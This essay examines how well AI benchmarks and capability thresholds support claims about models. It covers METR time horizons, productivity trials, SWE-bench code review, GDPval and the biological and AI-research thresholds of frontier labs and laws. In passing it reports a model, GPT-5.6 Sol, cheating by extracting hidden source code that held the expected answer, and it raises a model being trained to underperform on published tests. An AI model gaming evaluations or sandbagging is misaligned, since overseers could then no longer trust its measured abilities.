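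A model's level on these scales doesn't change when somebody adds other models to the study, but the researchers have to choose the abilities themselves. The team's *ADELE technical blog* presents this as an advantage, since a moderate set of predefined abilities replaces the search for factors. But good predictions show only that the ratings are useful, not that a model has a distinct part for logical reasoning. Some of the predictions' accuracy also comes from features that aren't abilities, including how easy an answer is to guess. Another team's *Scales++* (2025), a method for choosing smaller sets of test questions, has reused 16 of the scales, so the ratings are at least practical for others to apply.

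### Claims that name one ability

These studies undermine the inference from a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark to an ability that is specifically reasoning. They don't show that models can't reason. If every model improved at reasoning and at general knowledge at the same rate, a factor analysis would find no separate reasoning factor, however well the models reasoned.

Someone who claims that model A is better at reasoning than model B should also report how the two compare on other kinds of tasks. If A leads by the same margin on logic, history and translation, then A is better overall, and its lead on logic doesn't show a particular strength in reasoning. The claim is stronger if A's lead on several different reasoning tests is larger than its overall lead would predict. If the tests rank the models differently, as HellaSwag and GSM8K often did, the claim should name the kind of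 reasoning A is better at.

A claim about a model can specify demand levels. For example, "it reasons" could become "it usually solves problems up to level 3 in logical reasoning when the other demands are low". If one tester used level 2 problems and another used level 4 problems, they might seem to disagree about whether the model reasons, but both results could be consistent with the more specific claim.

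## Do test scores predict performance in real work?

A buyer may know that a model usually solves logic problems up to level 3 but not whether it can keep the company's accounts. That depends on the test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict performance outside the tests. Zhu's forecasts of one benchmark from others can't establish this. The best-known attempt to express test results in terms of work comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

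### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for version 1.1, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores every answer.

1. Professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need 30 and 120 minutes and two others fail, the task counts as a 60-minute task, since √(30 × 120) = 60.
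2. The model, in a harness that gives it tools, attempts each task six times without human help. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*: log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*. The model's results determine α and β.
4. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

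Suppose the fit for some model gives α = 6 and β = 1, with *t* in minutes.

| Human time | 16 min | 32 min | 64 min | 128 min | 256 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

This model's 50% horizon is 64 minutes, its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be under three minutes. METR publishes the 50% and 80% figures but not the 99% one, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken tasks.

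### The latest figures

GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% margin for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

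By spring the test was running out of hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", with a margin of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR labelled all figures above 16 hours unreliable.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper put the doubling time at about seven months.

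The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could become 5 or 28 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate could still be biased, because METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

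### Why "handles tasks of N hours" says too much

By definition, a model with a two-hour horizon fails about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who keeps bringing it the same kind of task may therefore see it succeed every time or never.

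The hours also depend on how well the worker knows the project. METR's professionals were skilled but new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has maintained the software for years might need much less time.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the horizon curve describes success at the end of tasks of different lengths, so the horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work before it goes wrong. The curve would show when failures happen within a task only if long tasks began in the same way as short ones, and that assumption failed in a controlled experiment.

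Finally, the horizon applies to a particular kind of task. When METR repeated the method in other fields, it found that horizons grew similarly but differed greatly in length. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

### Criticism of the task sample

Many critics think the tasks are too tidy and too few. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and had already reported that models did worse on the messy ones. It argued that performance on messy tasks was improving at a similar rate. This supports claims about the speed of progress, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a model can do today.

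*How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and at none lasting two to four. The fitted curve had to run between these results, and it crossed 50% at 59 minutes. METR responded by adding tasks, but 16-hour tasks then became scarce too.

The fitted curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also note that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times,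 so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

Sometimes the horizon depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR said the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

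The November update partly addresses the complaint about tidy tasks. METR asked models to design AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments, work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models scored arguments worse than people did. The newest models' designs were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

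### A week on the test, a few hours at the office

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If those tasks were like METR's, the agents' 50% horizon would be around two to four hours. METR's estimate from its own tasks was about a working week, at least ten times as long.

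The comparison is rough, because the tasks, the harness and the judges all differ. OpenAI's researchers also know their projects well, so a task that takes them three hours might take METR's freelancers a day or more, which would explain part of the gap. Success also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A manager who planned around METR's figure would have expected far too much of the agents on those coding tasks.

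### Does AI make developers faster?

A horizon measures what a model does alone, whereas most people at work use AI as a helper. METR tested AI as a helper in early 2025 in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

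The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Users' impressions are therefore poor evidence of whether a tool saves time, at least when the difference is this small.

The trial had few participants, and AI was least likely to help people like them because they already knew their code better than any model could. It also tested tools that are now several generations old, so the 19% figure doesn't measure the effect of current ones.

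METR started a larger trial in August 2025. By February 2026, it estimated that AI had cut the time tasks took by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit.

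METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot involved a single task with an easily measured outcome, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

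### Would maintainers accept the code?

The programs that grade coding benchmarks check whether the code works. The maintainers of a real project also care whether it is readable, has documentation and tests, and fits the rest of the software.

In August 2025 METR compared the two standards on 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was good enough to merge into the project without changes. METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish each piece, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken. So the model saved some work, but less than you would expect from its 38% pass rate.

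*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a METR note from March 2026, describes a review of 296 pieces of AI-written code by four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not rely on the automatic verdict, and they would have rejected about half of the code that passed. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, though. The same four accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. After METR corrected for this, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the AI-written code was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate.

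The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. The result therefore refutes the claim that a model that passes the benchmark produces code that is ready to use, but not the claim that it could do so with feedback. Audits of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct code, and this result shows that the benchmark also accepts code that maintainers would reject. The two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

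### Tests built from professional work

OpenAI's GDPval extends expert judgement to other professions. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to supply tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

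This evaluation is a far better basis for claims about paid work than an examination, and it specifies its comparison group unusually well. But each task comes with complete instructions and the necessary files, and the model submits its work only once. Professionals often have to find out what the client wants, and they lose time when a colleague sends the wrong file. The 83% is also a preference rate, and an expert may prefer one of two reports even if neither is fit to send.

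Scores are lower on tests that measure whether agents finish the work. In July 2026, agents completed about one in four tasks in a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). The benchmark covers more than 50 industries, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026). Newer models may do much better. On simulated nine-hour workdays, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6%, while 13 of the 18 models tested scored below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*.

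Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that employees of the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark scores. One small employer's standard can't represent the whole economy, but the people who needed the work judged it themselves.

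### A poor test or poor use?

When a high score doesn't lead to good results at work, the cause may be something other than the test. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, separates the possible causes. Andrew Bean, who also led the audit of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

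The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users often left out important symptoms and didn't always pick the right one of the models' suggestions. Neither scores on medical examination questions nor trials with simulated patients predicted these failures. The models date from 2024, so today's figures may differ.

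Whether this discredits the medical examination as a test depends on the claim being tested. The models could identify conditions from a complete description, as their scores suggested. But the scores were poor evidence that the public would make better decisions with the models' help, because the examination leaves out the conversation between the user and the model.

An evaluator can look for the cause by giving the system real tasks, all the relevant information and a skilled operator, and letting the people who need the work judge it. If the system still fails, as the one-attempt code did when maintainers judged it, the test is poor evidence that the system can do the work. If it succeeds with the skilled operator but not with ordinary users, the problem is how people use it, and training or a better interface may help. If it succeeds with ordinary users but few organisations have bought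 it, the cause is slow adoption, perhaps because of price, regulation or habit.

Sales and traffic are weak evidence about a test's validity. The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026) compared the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a month of traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models. Across 26 models, it found no relation between score and use, and the most-used model scored below the median. But the sample included only models among the 50 most used. A weak model gets onto that list only if it has some other attraction, such as a low price, so the selection hides part of any link between ability and use. A developer with a million simple messages to sort may also choose a cheap model while believing that an expensive one is more capable.

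A firm can test its own system before buying. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes controlled tests of a system for handling suppliers' invoices. The most capable and most expensive configuration performed worst. The article recommends testing the components together, because a strong model can do badly with the rest of the system.

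## Are the capability thresholds in safety rules precise enough to apply?

Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people make biological weapons by letting them try to make one. Several companies have nevertheless promised to act once a model can provide that help. Their policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, and laws in Europe and the United States now regulate the same risks.

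To apply a threshold, an assessor has to know whose ability the model raises, by how much, compared with what, and what evidence would show it.

### Helping a novice make a known weapon

The current versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each have a threshold for models that help people with limited skills or resources to make a biological weapon.

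| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ability? | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help? | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create known threats | Enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
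| Compared with what? | Not stated for this threshold | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| What evidence? | An argument from whatever tests suit the model | Tests with preset warning levels, then "holistic judgment" | Early-warning tests, expert assessment and some "subjective analysis" |

None of the three companies gives a figure for how much help is too much. OpenAI's baseline is the clearest, because an assessor could give a control group the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a new model will look more dangerous when compared with the tools of 2021 than with those of 2023, the baseline Anthropic used when it tested Claude Opus 4.

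Applying DeepMind's threshold requires information that no test of a model can supply. The threshold depends on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so an assessor must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

### Automating AI research

The second set of thresholds concerns models that speed up the development of AI itself.

| Threshold | What crosses it |
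|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further |
| OpenAI "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
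| DeepMind "acceleration" | Use of the model has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| DeepMind "automation" | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

If automation tripled the pace of AI progress and the trend was still steepening, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind could agree on those facts and still reach different verdicts under their own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold would be met, but OpenAI's test of speed for "Critical" would not. Whether DeepMind's was met would depend on what "substantially" means.

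The speed thresholds also depend on factors other than the model, including the supply of chips and the number of researchers. Anthropic's February 2026 text referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant faster progress.

In July Anthropic settled a harder case, where automated research only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but automated research doubled it again. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the automation, but no faster than before the shortage. Under the July text this doesn't cross the threshold, because Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

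### How Anthropic reached a verdict on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company's biological threshold was much like its current one. A model needed "AI Safety Level 3" protections if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to develop biological weapons. These protections include filters that block help with weapons and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

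In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic described a trial of "uplift", meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the first group an average of 25% and the second 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic combined this with other tests, including these:

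| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second virology task | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions about weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 |
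| Designing DNA that evades screening | One viable design that evades several screening methods | None |

In the planning trial, Opus 4's result was 2.53, below the 2.8 limit for acceptable risk, and every participant made mistakes that would have ruined the plan. Anthropic still considered the result too close to the limit to rule the capability out. This was reasonable because, with groups this small, the uncertainty around 2.53 extends well past 2.8, whether the published ±13 points on each average are standard deviations or margins of error.

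The trial could not have reached the upper threshold, the ratio that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25%, so even if the other group's plans had all scored 100%, the ratio would have been only 4. The trial could still have failed to clear a model.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company activated the protections for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It had not determined that they were needed, and said it might remove them after further study. The decision therefore does not prove that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon.

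The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, both in the middle zone where Anthropic requires more evidence. Its ratio in the planning trial was 1.70, and Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold. The numbers limited the possible decisions, but experts' impressions of the two models also influenced the outcome.

### Showing that a model lacks an ability

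One success can show that a model has an ability, but a claim that it lacks one depends on how well the testers looked for it. For dangerous abilities, testers usually argue from an easier task. For example, they assume that a model able to guide someone through making a weapon could also answer certain virology questions. If a model can't answer them, they conclude that it can't provide the guidance. This argument fails if a model could be dangerous without the easier skill, or if the testers didn't bring out the model's best performance.

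Passing the easier test is much weaker evidence of a capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 says that some tests can help rule out a capability, but passing them doesn't establish it. Once every new model passes, the test is saturated and can't rule anything out. The virology questions with images were already saturated, since the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had also beaten the experts.

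Testers can write harder questions, but failing them is less reassuring because a dangerous model might fail them too. Anthropic had this problem with a set of questions on creative biology. Its makers expected experts to score only about 10%, and nobody knew what score would indicate danger. Anthropic declined to treat the results as strong evidence of safety. It feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which each model does slightly better than the last and no single increase looks alarming.

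Trials with people are a more direct test because they measure how much a model helps them, but they are slow and expensive. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed only Anthropic, out of seven developers, as having reported one. Even in these trials, participants produce only a written plan. Anthropic calls the trials much weaker than real scenarios, which also demand laboratory skill, materials and persistence. It was unsure how much hands-on skill matters, and used a probabilistic model to estimate real risk from its results. After the Opus 4 decision, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI asked whether such tests measure the danger at all.

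A safety margin can cover some of what tests miss. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, so that a model should not reach a main threshold between rounds of testing without first triggering an alert. If a model triggers an alert but still seems far from the main threshold, the company may move the alert. That is sensible if the alert was badly placed, but it means the margin depends on the company's judgement. Anthropic's original policy set a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because nobody could predict abilities well enough to justify it.

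### The verdicts of 2026

Anthropic now treats its leading models as having crossed the novice threshold, which it calls CB-1. Whether they have crossed CB-2, which concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, is an open question. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

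The CB-2 threshold is more specific than the novice threshold, but verdicts on it have become less certain. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. The verdict therefore depends on the difference between significantly helping experts and replacing them. Anthropic had reworded the threshold the month before to better match the danger it had in mind.

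For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed this decision, found that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May 2026, before either model's release. An old test can still be good, but if it is too easy for newer models, it provides little evidence that they fall short of CB-2.

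The evidence on AI research has changed in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. That criticism doesn't show that any model had crossed the threshold.

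As of July, Anthropic still said that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers. But according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, and it was less confident in rating the risk as low.

A threshold can also leave it unclear what a company must do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI tightened security and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as "Critical" and on who decides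 that the new controls are adequate.

### Computing power as a legal substitute

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these judgements by starting from something easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This standard is relative to other models, so it changes as they advance and doesn't identify a fixed level of danger. Two assessors could also choose different tests for the comparison.

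The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate models below this threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach.

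Engineers can estimate the number of operations with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed for human in the Turing test trials, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10²⁵. This is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Two people with the training records would agree on this, and a developer can work it out before training begins.

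The formula doesn't measure what a model can do, however. Training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. If efficiency tripled annually, as in an example in Anthropic's policy, developers could match a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations after a little over two years. A better harness can also raise a model's scores after training, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

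Computing power is better suited to selecting models for closer examination than to making a final judgment about them, and it will miss some efficient ones. The closer examination still requires a capability threshold. SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own, but they must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose, and its threshold for helping novices make weapons repeats the wording of the company's voluntary policy.

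The two documents differ on how much harm counts. For legal purposes, OpenAI includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In its voluntary policy, "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the legal standard but not the voluntary one.

Changing a name does not change such rules. On 29 September 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". As the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order left the legal definition unchanged, so the term still covers the same systems, including many that nobody would call superintelligent.

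### Should thresholds stay vague?

Anthropic defends leaving some details open, saying it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Tests fixed years ahead may miss new dangers or require costly safeguards for harmless models. In 2023, for example, Anthropic set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later it decided that the abilities it had described did not warrant stronger safeguards.

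Exact rules are also easier to game. A developer could stop training just short of 10²⁵ operations, or train a model to do badly on the published test questions. In biology, publishing the tests might help an attacker, which is one reason Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results secret. A panel that can weigh all the evidence is harder to fool with one low score.

But the people who exercise this judgement usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its risk assessments, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version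 better organised than the old one but "underspecified", and objects that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

Frequent revision makes this worse, even when each change is an improvement. If a company rewrites a threshold shortly before deciding that a model falls short of it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change made the wording more accurate or just suited the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

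A company could keep a broad threshold and still publish, before testing each model, the results it would count as ruling the capability out. It would not have to follow those figures. Anthropic stated its 2.8 line for Opus 4, so readers can see that it departed from that line in the cautious direction. They could not have seen this if Anthropic had stated only the phrase "significantly help".

Outside reviewers can check the remaining judgement, as METR did in 2026. However, Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one, or if a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research is heavily redacted. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.
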